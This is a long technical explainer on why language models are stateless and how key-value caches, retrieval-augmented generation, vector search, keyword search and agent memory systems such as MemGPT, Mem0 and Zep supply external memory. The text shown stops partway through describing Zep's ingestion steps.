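# Retrieval and vector databases as external memory for language models: how they work, where they fail, and whether they amount to real state

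## What does it mean to call a language model stateless?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets during training. After release the weights stay fixed no matter how many people chat with the model, and a model whose weights are fixed is called frozen.

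Any information a language model needs that isn't in its weights has to be in its input. Developers usually supply it by keeping text in an external store, such as a database, a search index or a folder of files, and having a program copy text from the store into the input. The best-known method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches the store for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the input before the model answers. Many RAG systems search with a vector database, which stores a list of numbers for each passage and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request. Companies use these systems so that a chatbot can answer from their own documents or an assistant can use something a user told it months earlier.

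Engineers call a language model stateless because it carries nothing over from one use to the next, which is why it needs external memory.

### One call

A program uses a language model by sending a request and receiving a response, an exchange known as a call. Two things determine the result:

y = f(weights, context)

Here the context is all the text in the request, f is the fixed arithmetic of the network, and y is the output, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The context has a maximum length, called the context window, which developers measure in tokens. The software around the network picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the context and runs the network again until the answer is complete. OpenAI therefore warns its customers that identical requests may give different outputs. The probabilities, though, depend only on the weights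 and the text, so a customer who has sent ten thousand requests gets the same probabilities for the same words as a customer sending a first one.

A chatbot keeps track of a conversation because the application sends the whole conversation again with every message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default and tells them to send the full history each time. In the guide's example, the first request contains only the greeting "Hello, Claude" and is 12 tokens long. The second asks for a description of language models and is 30 tokens long, because it also contains the greeting and the reply. A developer can even write a reply that Claude never produced, put it into the history as Claude's own, and get a continuation that follows from it, because the model has no record of its own to check the reply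 against.

The same goes for the reasoning that current models generate before they answer. OpenAI tells developers who manage the history themselves to keep every item of a response and send them all back, including reasoning items that the company has encrypted. The developer's program carries the model's earlier reasoning from one call to the next without being able to read it.

Resending the history with every request greatly increases the number of tokens sent. In a chat of 40 exchanges, each 500 tokens long, the last request carries 39 earlier exchanges, the one before it 38, and so on. Over the whole chat, the application sends about 390,000 tokens of old text for a conversation of 20,000 tokens.

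### State, and two things that look like it

Computer science has a standard definition of state, which comes from the theory of simple machines. A machine has a current state s and receives an input x. Two rules describe it:

next state = δ(s, x)

output = λ(s, x)

A subway turnstile is a simple example of a system with state. It stays shut if someone pushes it before paying and turns if they push it after paying. The push is the same both times, so the difference must come from something the turnstile retains from the past, in this case whether someone has paid. A practical test for state is therefore to give a system the same input after two different histories and see whether its output can differ because of them.

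A language model on its own fails the test because f has no state s. The chat application passes because it keeps the transcript as its state. δ appends the new message and the reply to the transcript, and λ runs the model on the transcript plus the new message. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes an agent (a model that software runs in a loop, with tools, over many steps) as a similar pair of functions, one that reads from a memory to choose an action and one that computes the next contents of the memory. People disagree about whether a model and its store together have state in any sense that matters. The claim that f alone has none is much less contested, but two features of real systems seem to contradict it.

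One is the key-value cache. For each token in the context, every layer of the network computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the network compares the newest position with the keys of all earlier ones and blends the corresponding values. In the standard design, later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so a server can save them instead of recomputing them at each step. The saved data takes up a lot of memory. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that is 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 256 kibibytes. A context of 10,000 tokens therefore takes up about 2.44 gibibytes, more than 60,000 times the size of the English text itself.

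The cache closely resembles state because it is a large object in the machine's memory that grows as the conversation goes on and affects every later token. But the server can delete it and lose only time, because it can recompute the cache from the weights and the text. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the serving program vLLM, describes how this works when a graphics processor runs out of memory. The server drops a request's cache, later joins the original prompt to the tokens generated so far, and rebuilds the whole cache in a single pass.

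Shi and colleagues replayed 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with a median answer of about 17,000 tokens, on servers too full to hold every cache. When the servers dropped caches and rebuilt them later, a single pause took up to 72% of a request's lifetime, including the wait for free memory. Their system, which instead copies caches to ordinary memory and schedules their return, halved the time per token for the slowest 1% of requests. Engineers call such arrangements stateful. *Stateful Large Language Model Serving with Pensieve* (2023) uses the word for a server that keeps a conversation's keys and values between turns, though that server also discards some of them when memory runs short and recomputes them later. Network engineers have a better term, soft state, for information that speeds up a system and that the system can regenerate if it is lost.

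Model providers also keep caches between calls, so that a long conversation costs less to resend. On most of OpenAI's recent models, processing a passage once and reusing it nine times costs 2.15 times as much as one ordinary pass, compared with 10 times without the cache. A request can reuse cached text only if its opening text matches it exactly, so the cache cannot add any fact that the request lacks. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that when there is no match, the server processes the full text again.

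Anthropic promises that caching doesn't change a response, which would be true in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three small open models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache, using the 16-bit numbers common in practice. The output text diverged in every case, even with randomness switched off, because using the cache changes the order in which the same quantities are added, and so changes the rounding errors. With 32-bit numbers, the differences in output vanished. A 16-bit cache therefore holds slightly more than the text, which a purist could call real state, but the extra is only a trace of the order of the additions and gives the model no more information about what the user said.

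The other apparent exception is an interface that stores the conversation for the developer. OpenAI describes its Responses API as stateful. A program can send a new message with the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's server looks up the rest. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit on items in its separate conversation objects. Anthropic has a similar beta feature, message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. In both cases the state is a record in the provider's database, and the server sends the history to the model again with each new message. OpenAI therefore charges for all the earlier input tokens in the chain on every call, even when the developer has sent only one new line.

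### Three places where information can persist

Information that affects a model's answers can sit in the weights, in the context or in an external store. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two groups, internal and external, and counts both weights and key-value caches as internal. That grouping is awkward for asking what survives from one day to the next, because a cache lasts minutes or hours and grows with every token, while the weights last as long as the model does. It makes more sense to group the cache with the context, since the server computes the cache from it.

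| Place | How long information lasts there | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Training |
| Context | One call (its key-value cache may last from minutes to a day) | Whoever assembles the request, and each token the model adds |
| External store | Until someone deletes it or it expires | Any person or program with permission to write |

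The places also differ in size. A context window has to hold the input, the model's reasoning and its answer together, while a store can hold millions of documents. The model processes only the few documents that a program copies from the store into the context.

Suppose a user tells a cooking assistant on Monday that they are allergic to peanuts, then opens a new chat on Friday and asks for a quick noodle recipe. If the assistant has no external memory, its context on Friday contains only the developer's instructions and the noodle request. The recipe is as likely to include peanut sauce as it would be for a new user who made the same request.

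The model's weights never held the allergy, so the model did not forget it. Monday's chat did not change the weights, and a later model would learn of the allergy only if the developer trained on that chat. OpenAI, for one, says it does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees. The key-value cache from Monday is gone, since OpenAI keeps one for 24 hours at most, and Friday's request could not have reused it anyway because it opens with different text. Monday's messages may well still be on the provider's server, within the 30-day retention period. They have no effect unless the application supplies their identifier, and it has no reason to do so for a new question about noodles.

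A program with an external store can save the note "allergic to peanuts" under a user's account on Monday and copy it into a request on Friday. The model's weights are the same, but the context is different, so the model is now unlikely to suggest peanut sauce. If there is only one note, the program can include it in every request. After two years of chats there may be thousands, and the program must find the one about peanuts in response to a message that mentions neither peanuts nor allergies. Du gives the example of a medical triage agent, where missing an allergy record could be life-threatening.

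### The knowledge cutoff

The allergy is missing from the model's weights because it is private, but public facts can also be missing because they are too new. Developers train a model on text collected up to some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the weights contain nothing about later events. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021 and GPT-5's was September 2024. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its training data was already eleven months out of date at release, and the gap has grown since.

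The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training text has less about the last months before the cutoff, and a model may be up to date on one subject and a year behind on another. The function f gives probabilities for the next token whatever the question, so a question about later events doesn't produce an error message. The most likely continuation of "the current recommended dose is" may be the dose from before the guideline changed. Developers train their models to flag that they may be out of date, or to run a web search, but an outdated answer can still read as fluently as a correct one.

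Training a new model takes months and a great deal of money, so it isn't practical for every change in a price list or drug guideline. Adding the current text to the context takes seconds, and it works for the guideline just as it does for the allergy note. The new guideline supplies the new dose, but the model still interprets it using weights trained on data from before the cutoff.

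## How does retrieval put stored text in front of the model?

A cooking assistant with two years of saved notes has to find the one about a peanut allergy when the user asks only for a quick noodle recipe. Most retrieval systems do this in two stages. Ahead of time, a program cuts the stored documents into passages, computes a vector for each passage, and indexes the vectors. When a request arrives, the program computes a vector for it, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and often reorders them with a slower but more accurate method. It then pastes the best few into the prompt and calls the model.

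### Chunks and embeddings

Engineers call the passages chunks and usually make them a few hundred tokens long. An embedding is a single vector of fixed length, so one embedding for a whole staff handbook would blend the fire drill with the holiday policy, and a search for either would match it only weakly. Short chunks also take up less of the context window. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical pipeline as the baseline for an experiment. Its chunks were 300 tokens long, and neighbouring chunks shared 60 tokens so that a sentence cut at one boundary would probably appear whole in the next chunk. The model received at most five chunks per question, or 1,500 tokens, which is less than 1% of its 200,000-token window.

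Chunk size is a compromise. Very small chunks match precisely but can break a chain of reasoning into pieces that mean little alone, while large ones surround the relevant line with other text. Du favours indexing at several sizes and selecting the right one during search.

The embedding model is a neural network separate from the language model that answers. It turns a text into a vector with a fixed number of values, 1,024 in the Amazon pipeline. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, adjusting the weights until the vectors in each pair lie close together and those of unrelated texts lie far apart. Nobody chooses what the individual values stand for. Each embedding model arranges texts in its own way, so the query and the chunks have to go through the same model, or through two models trained as a pair. A company that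 switches to a different embedding model must recompute every vector in its store.

### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query vector q and a chunk vector c:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The dot product q · c multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results, and |q| is the length of q. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding model had only two dimensions and gave the request "a quick noodle recipe" the vector (4, 3), which has length 5. With invented vectors for three saved notes, the calculation goes like this:

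| Stored note | Vector | Dot product with query | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to peanuts | (3, 4) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 5 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Bought a rice cooker in March | (5, 12) | 20 + 36 = 56 | 13 | 56 / 65 = 0.86 |
| Prefers window seats on flights | (−3, 4) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 5 | 0 |

A search for the single closest note returns the allergy note. Ranking by dot product would have returned the rice cooker note, because its vector is longer. Many systems avoid this by scaling every vector to length 1. The dot product then equals the cosine, and the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 − 2cos, so all three measures put the notes in the same order. A real embedding model might well place the allergy note further from a recipe request than in this example, which is one reason vector search misses passages that matter.

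### Searching without comparing everything

The simplest search compares the query with every stored vector and keeps the k best. It is exact, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of vectors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) searched 21 million Wikipedia passages. With 768 numbers per vector, an exact search would read about 65 gigabytes of vectors and do about 16 billion multiplications for each question. Methods that skip most of the comparisons and still guarantee the right answer work well only when vectors have few dimensions. Vector databases therefore usually run an approximate search, which occasionally misses one of the nearest vectors. Engineers measure its quality by recall, here the share of the true k nearest vectors that the search returns.

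The most common index for approximate search is the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, introduced. It links each stored vector to a limited number of nearby ones and arranges the links in layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a random sample of the one below. With common settings about one vector in 16 moves up a layer, so a store of 15 million has about 940,000 vectors in the second layer, 59,000 in the third and only a few at the top. Links in the sparse upper layers cover long distances. A search goes as follows:

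1. Start from a fixed entry vector in the top layer.
2. Compute how far each linked neighbour is from the query, move to the closest, and repeat until no neighbour is closer than the current vector.
3. Drop down one layer, start from the same vector, and repeat the walk with shorter links.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the best vectors found so far instead of only one. Take the closest vector on the list whose links are still unexplored, and check its neighbours. Stop when the closest unexplored candidate is further from the query than the worst vector on the full list.
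5. Return the k best vectors on the list.

A search that always moves closer to the query can stop at a vector that is closer than all its neighbours, even though an even closer one lies elsewhere in the graph. The list in step 4 reduces this risk because the search also explores from vectors that are not the closest found so far. Making the list longer, through a setting called ef, raises recall but requires more distance calculations. Because of the layers, the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors.

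*Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) compares exact search with approximate search using an HNSW index on a desktop computer. On the largest of 29 test collections, 14.9 million biomedical documents, exact search handled 2.6 queries per second and HNSW handled 56. Exact search scored 0.415 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten, and HNSW scored 0.015 lower. Building the HNSW index took 76 minutes, while storing the vectors without one took 10. For collections under 100,000 documents, the difference in speed was negligible, so an assistant with a few thousand notes would gain little from an approximate index.

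High recall here means only that approximate search returns mostly the same chunks as exact search. Even an index with perfect recall returns the chunks with the closest vectors, whether or not they answer the question. On the same biomedical collection, a keyword formula from the 1990s scored 0.522, and its lead over the embedding model was about seven times as large as the score lost by using approximate search.

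### Keyword search, hybrid search and reranking

That formula is BM25. It scores a chunk d by adding up a contribution from each word t of the query that occurs in it:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and L is the chunk's length divided by the average length. The constants k₁ and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. Among 10,000 chunks, a word that appears in five has a weight of 7.5, and a word that appears in half has a weight of 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a chunk of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, ten occurrences multiply it by 1.96, and the multiplier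 always stays below 2.2.

BM25 needs no embedding model. The search engine keeps an inverted index, which lists the chunks that contain each word, and looks up only the words in the query. BM25 is good at finding part numbers, surnames and error codes, but a search for "peanut" scores a note that mentions only groundnuts as zero. Embeddings can match different words with similar meanings, and they do better on most tests. In Lin's comparison, the embedding model beat BM25 on 26 of the 29 collections. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), the embedding method that Lewis and colleagues built on raised recall in the top 20 results by 9 to 19 percentage points over BM25 when it appeared in 2020.

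Keyword search and vector search often find different relevant passages, so many systems run both and merge the results, an approach called hybrid search. Adding the scores makes little sense, because a BM25 score can be 30 and a cosine cannot exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions instead. Each chunk's score is the sum of 1 / (60 + rank) over the lists it appears in. A chunk that comes third for keywords and second for vectors gets 1/63 + 1/62, or 0.032. It ranks above a chunk that comes first in one list and is absent from the other, which gets 1/61, or 0.016. Systems may also filter by stored labels, such as a date or a user's account, to search only the chunks that could apply.

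Reranking scores the chunks found by the earlier search again, more carefully, and reorders them, but it cannot add chunks that the search missed. An embedding model computes each chunk's vector before anyone asks a question, so the vector cannot depend on the question. A reranker usually takes the question and one chunk together as a single input and outputs a score for the pair, which lets it compare individual words in one with individual words in the other. This requires a full run of a neural network for every chunk, which is impractical for 21 million passages but feasible for the best 50 or 100.

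### From the request to the prompt

A user's message is often a poor search query. In Du's example, a user asks an agent "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs a crash log from two sessions earlier. Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite the request as a fuller query before the search, or write several queries and merge the results. Some use a model trained to decide whether to search.

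Once the search has returned its chunks, the program assembles the prompt as ordinary text. For the noodle request, it might put the developer's instructions first, then the heading "Notes about this user" with the five best notes and their dates, and then the request itself. The language model that writes the answer, called the reader, receives this text but not the vectors, which are used only for the search. A developer can therefore pair any embedding model with any reader and see exactly which passages the reader was given. The reader may still fail to use a note, because nothing in its computation forces it to favor retrieved text over what its weights make likely.

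### Search as a tool

In the pipeline described so far, the program searches once and the model does not control the search. Agents increasingly direct their own searches. The developer describes one or more search tools in the prompt, the model writes a query, the software runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model either searches again or answers. *A-RAG* (2026) gives the model embedding search and keyword search as separate tools. The keyword tool's description includes an instruction to use specific terms of one to three words, and the tool returns short snippets with their chunk identifiers.

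The simplest form of retrieval has no index. Subramanian and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a folder of PDF files and a command line. Their agent listed the files and their properties, wrote a text-search command, read the output, and then either refined the search or stopped. Across five sets of documents, it averaged 91% of the vector pipeline's answer-correctness score. Its worst result was 80%, on a collection of essays. On company financial reports, the agent scored about 6 points higher than the pipeline, though the pipeline got only 24% there.

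Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Is Grep All You Need?*, using models from early 2026 and 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep is a decades-old program that prints every line matching a pattern. It beat vector search in all ten combinations of model and agent software when the software placed search results directly in the context. Claude Opus 4.6 in the team's own software, for instance, answered 93.1% correctly with grep and 83.6% with vector search, a difference of 11 questions.

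Their second experiment undercuts that result. With the same model, software and full chat histories, vector search won by 92.2% to 89.7%. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the software, the same model's score with grep rose from 76.7% in the first experiment to 94.0% in the second. That shift is larger than most of the differences between the search methods. The team's own software also began each run with 15 results from a vector search, so its grep results don't reflect grep alone. Sen and colleagues point out that the answers in these chats are often literal dates and names, which suit pattern matching. The safest reading is that a capable agent with plain text search can compete with a vector database on such questions, and that small details of the software matter as much as the choice of search. For example, when the team saved results to a file for the agent to open instead of placing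 them in the context, GPT-5.4's score with grep in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

Coding agents already work mostly on files. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* advises developers to split their instructions into a tree of files that the agent can load as needed, instead of keeping everything in one central file.

### The original RAG

Lewis and colleagues described retrieval in the language of probability. Let x be the question, z a passage and y the answer. The system retrieves the top few passages and computes

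p(y|x) ≈ Σ over z of p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's probability for the passage. It comes from the dot products between the question's vector and the passages' vectors, after an exponential and a rescaling that make the probabilities add up to 1. The second is the probability that the language model, given the question and that one passage, writes the answer. In this version, called RAG-Sequence, each passage has to account for the whole answer. In the other version, RAG-Token, the system takes the sum afresh at every token:

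p(y|x) ≈ Π over i of [ Σ over z of p(z|x) × p(yᵢ|x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

The difference matters when an answer needs facts from two passages. Suppose the retriever gives two passages a probability of 0.5 each, and the answer has two tokens. The first passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second token 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the full answer under each passage, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both, so the average is also 0.09. RAG-Token averages over the passages at each token, which gives 0.5 both times, so the full answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

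In an example from the paper, RAG-Token was asked to write a quiz clue for "Hemingway". It drew mainly on one passage as it began the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the weight spread evenly over the passages. The language model could complete the titles from its own parameters, and the passages had only steered it towards them.

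Lewis and colleagues trained the language model together with the part of the retriever that embeds questions, using question-answer pairs with no labels for relevant passages. If a passage made the right answer more likely, training raised its probability of being retrieved for similar questions. They kept the passage vectors fixed because recomputing 21 million of them during training would have taken a lot of compute. With a 400-million-parameter language model, the system answered 44.5% of a standard set of real search questions exactly right. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, answered 34.5%.

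Lewis and colleagues also tested whether replacing the store would update the system's answers. They asked who held each of 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using an index of Wikipedia from either date. With the 2016 index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model's weights were the same throughout. They called the index a non-parametric memory, as opposed to the parametric memory in the weights, though whether it counts as memory is a separate question.

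Most systems now called RAG put all the retrieved chunks into one prompt instead of computing either sum, so the answer's probability is p(y|x, z₁, …, z_k). This lets the model compare passages, which the 2020 system could not do because it processed each one separately. But the retriever's probabilities drop out of the calculation, so they no longer weight the best match above a chunk that barely made the top five.

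### Retrieval inside the network

Several designs from the same period put retrieval into the workings of the model instead of into its input. The nearest neighbour language model (kNN-LM), which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, proposed, stores no passages. It runs a trained model over a large text once and saves, for every position, the network's internal vector and the word that came next. When the model later predicts a word, the system finds the saved vectors closest to the current one, turns their next words into a probability distribution, and mixes it with the model's own:

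p(y|x) = λ × p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y|x)

With λ at 0.25, a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 and the neighbours give 0.8 ends up at 0.35. On a Wikipedia benchmark, this lowered perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. Adding a similar lookup over the document in progress lowered it to 15.79. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store built from 3 billion, had a lower perplexity (13.73) than a model trained on all 3 billion (15.17).

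*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) added retrieval to pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from raw text. The model used retrieved passages to fill in missing words, as in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", with the same sum over passages that Lewis and colleagues adopted a few months later. Training raised a passage's score only if the passage made the missing word more likely than the average retrieved passage did. But every change to the embedding weights made the stored passage vectors out of date, so a second program re-embedded the whole collection every few hundred training steps.

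The largest of these systems was RETRO, described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021). It divided the input into chunks of 64 tokens and looked up similar chunks in a database of about 2 trillion tokens. The lookup took 10 milliseconds. Each result came with the 64 tokens that had followed it in its original document. A small network encoded the results, and extra layers in the main network blended them into the predictions for the next chunk. RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters, which suggested that a model could leave much of its factual knowledge in a database. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a later system, Atlas, performed well with only a few training examples, and its developers could update its store without changing the generator.

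These designs need access to the inside of the network. The kNN-LM uses the model's internal vectors, REALM trains the model and the retriever together, and RETRO adds new layers. A developer who can reach a model only through a provider's API can do none of this, but can still add retrieved text to the prompt. This approach also lets the developer replace the reader, the embedding model or the store without rebuilding the others. However, pasted chunks take up space in the context window, while RETRO's retrieved passages do not.

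## How do agents write their own memories to a store?

When a retrieval system searches a staff handbook or a copy of Wikipedia, people have already decided what belongs in it, and the system only has to find the right passage. An agent's past arrives as raw chat, tool output and error messages, most of which will never matter again. *CLAG* (Roh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes most standard RAG systems as read-only, because queries search the index and never change it. A store that holds an agent's past also needs a program or a model to decide what to write down, merge, replace and delete.

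### Writing, maintaining and reading

The two functions with which Du describes an agent, one for choosing an action and one for updating the memory, are in simplified form:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

Here x is the input, a the action, M the memory and M′ its next contents. R finds the text in M that is relevant to x, and the language model π also uses the current goals g. U uses the result of the action, o, and any score r for how well things went. The simplest U appends the new text. According to Du, a good U also summarizes, removes duplicates, ranks notes by priority, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes notes.

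Suppose someone asks a cooking assistant, "Can you do satay without the peanuts? I'm allergic." After the reply, the program sends the exchange to a language model with instructions to list facts worth keeping, and the model returns "User is allergic to peanuts". It could also have returned "User likes satay", or returned only that and missed the allergy. The program embeds the returned fact and saves it with the date and the user's account.

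The user will probably mention the allergy again, and a careless program would save a second copy. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, store facts as nodes in a graph and check each new node against the old ones, first by title and then by embedding. If the cosine similarity is above 0.92, their program treats the two as the same and raises a counter on the old node. Every 400 conversational turns it also scores each node:

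score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × links + 0.20 × age

Recency halves every 90 days after the last use, and the age term halves every 1,000 turns after the node's creation. The program deletes nodes that score below 0.10. A node with no links that has gone unused for the 270 days and 2,000 turns since its creation scores about 0.09, so the program deletes it. The formula doesn't measure how serious a fact is, so the score of an allergy falls at the same rate as that of a favourite colour.

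On Friday the user asks for a quick noodle recipe, and the program searches the store and pastes the allergy note into the prompt. Friday's exchange then goes through the same writing step, so the next memory may come from the assistant's reply. Du calls this a feedback loop, in which one bad write can affect many later steps.

Some systems also revise old notes when a new one arrives. In CLAG, a small language model assigns each new note to a cluster of notes on the same topic, links it to its nearest neighbours there, and decides whether to rewrite each neighbour. The rewritten version replaces the old one. Roh and colleagues confine the rewriting to one cluster so that adding a note about cooking can't change one about travel.

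Du distinguishes three ways to control all this. A developer can write fixed rules, as Rusu and colleagues did for deletion. They can give the model memory commands, explain them in a prompt, and let it decide. Or they can train a model to make the decisions well.

### Paging text in and out of the context

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model decide what to store. It borrows its design from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the computer has by moving data between fast main memory and a slower disk. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and databases as the disk. The need was obvious in 2023, when GPT-4's window held only about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 chat messages.

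MemGPT divides the context into three parts. The first holds fixed instructions, including a description of the memory commands. The second, the working context, is a block of limited size for key facts about the user and the agent's persona. Only the model's commands can change it. The third is a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Outside the context, one database (recall storage) keeps every message, and another (archival storage) keeps any longer text the model saves.

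When the context is about 70% full, the software adds a warning to the queue, and the model can use the remaining space to save what matters. At 100%, the software removes messages amounting to about half the window and has the model write a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. The model can still search for the removed messages in recall storage. With GPT-4, the warning would come at about 5,700 tokens, and the software would remove about 4,100 tokens, or some 80 messages of average length.

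Keeping the originals matters because repeated summarizing loses detail. Du describes an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and, after a week, has summarized its history at least three times. An instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, may remain after the first round but be lost by the third.

The model writes its commands as text, such as one to append a line to the working context. A parser checks the command, the software runs it, and the result or error message goes back into the context. The model can add a flag to a command to run again immediately, so it can search, read one page of results and search again before it answers. Scheduled events can also start the model when no user is present. MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

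In this design the peanut allergy belongs in the working context. The model then sees it in every prompt and can handle Friday's noodle request without a search. But the working context has a fixed size, so the model must choose which facts to keep there and which to look up when needed.

### Keeping everything and ranking it

*Generative Agents* (2023) took nearly the opposite approach. It describes a simulated town whose 25 characters run on a language model. Each character has a memory stream, a list of everything it has observed, down to an empty refrigerator. The program doesn't edit or delete these records, so ranking has to do most of the work. Each record's score is the sum of three parts:

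- Recency starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the record, so it halves in just under six days.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program saves the record. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation.

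The program rescales each part so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then adds the parts with equal weight. With invented figures, a request for a noodle recipe could give these scores:

| Stored note | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Cosine | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to peanuts | 24 | 9 | 0.40 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.00 |
| Likes udon more than spaghetti | 72 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.58 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.83 |
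| Watched a video about ramen shops | 168 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 + 0 + 0.67 = 0.67 |

The allergy would rank last by cosine similarity alone. It ranks first here because the model rated it as serious and an earlier request retrieved it the day before. Each retrieval makes a note count as recent again, so a note that is retrieved often tends to keep being retrieved. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based agent memories still use this scheme.

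The characters also write new memories by drawing conclusions from old ones, a process called reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the latest 100 records and prompts it for the three most salient questions those records could answer. It retrieves records for each question, prompts the model for insights that cite the records behind them, and saves the insights in the stream. Later reflections can build on earlier ones.

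The paper illustrates the difference with a character named Klaus, who must choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. From raw observations alone, he picks Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he passes often but hardly knows. With reflections in the store, such as one about his own dedication to research, he picks Maria, who also does research. Du gives a more everyday example of the same step, in which three records of a user correcting a date format become one note that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY.

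### Adding, updating and deleting facts

A log of everything grows without limit, and much of it repeats. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described a system that stores short facts instead and reconciles each new one with the old. It works on one exchange at a time, usually a user's message and the assistant's reply. A language model receives the exchange together with a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it, and lists the facts worth saving. For each fact, the program retrieves the ten most similar memories by vector search and shows them to the model, which chooses one of four operations:

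- ADD saves the fact as a new memory.
- UPDATE extends an existing memory with the new detail.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP changes nothing.

The first mention of the allergy would lead to ADD, and a repetition would lead to NOOP. If the user later said that the allergy includes cashews too, the model would probably choose UPDATE. The model can only reconcile a fact with memories that the search returned, so if the old note isn't among those ten, the program saves a second version and keeps the old one.

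Mem0, the company behind the system, has since dropped most of this. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key details of the original fact, and deletions sometimes removed information that mattered later. Since April 2026, a single model call extracts facts and adds them without updating or deleting old ones. In an example from Mem0's *Platform* guide for developers, a user moves from New York to San Francisco. The store now keeps both facts, and the search is supposed to rank the current one higher; a later section covers how well such ranking works. Dropping the second call cut the typical extraction time from about two seconds to one. The system also saves what the assistant said, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", which the old version often ignored.

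Mem0 has moved memory maintenance from write time to read time. Its search now combines vector similarity, keywords and the names of people and places, and it ranks memories lower when they haven't been used for a while, without deleting them. The drawback is that the store keeps growing, so the company suggests expiry dates or periodic clean-ups for customers who need to limit its size.

### Facts with dates

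A third option is to keep the old fact and record when it stopped being true. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, built a commercial memory service this way, on a component called Graphiti. It stores memories as a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes stand for people, places and things and the links between them carry facts. Adding a message takes several steps:

1. The program saves the original message with the time the user sent it.
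2. A language model reads the message with the four before it and lists the entities it mentions.
3. The program searches for existing nodes with similar names, and the model decides whether any is the same entity.
4. The model extracts the facts that link the entities. The program compares each one only with existing facts between the same two entities, to avoid duplicates.
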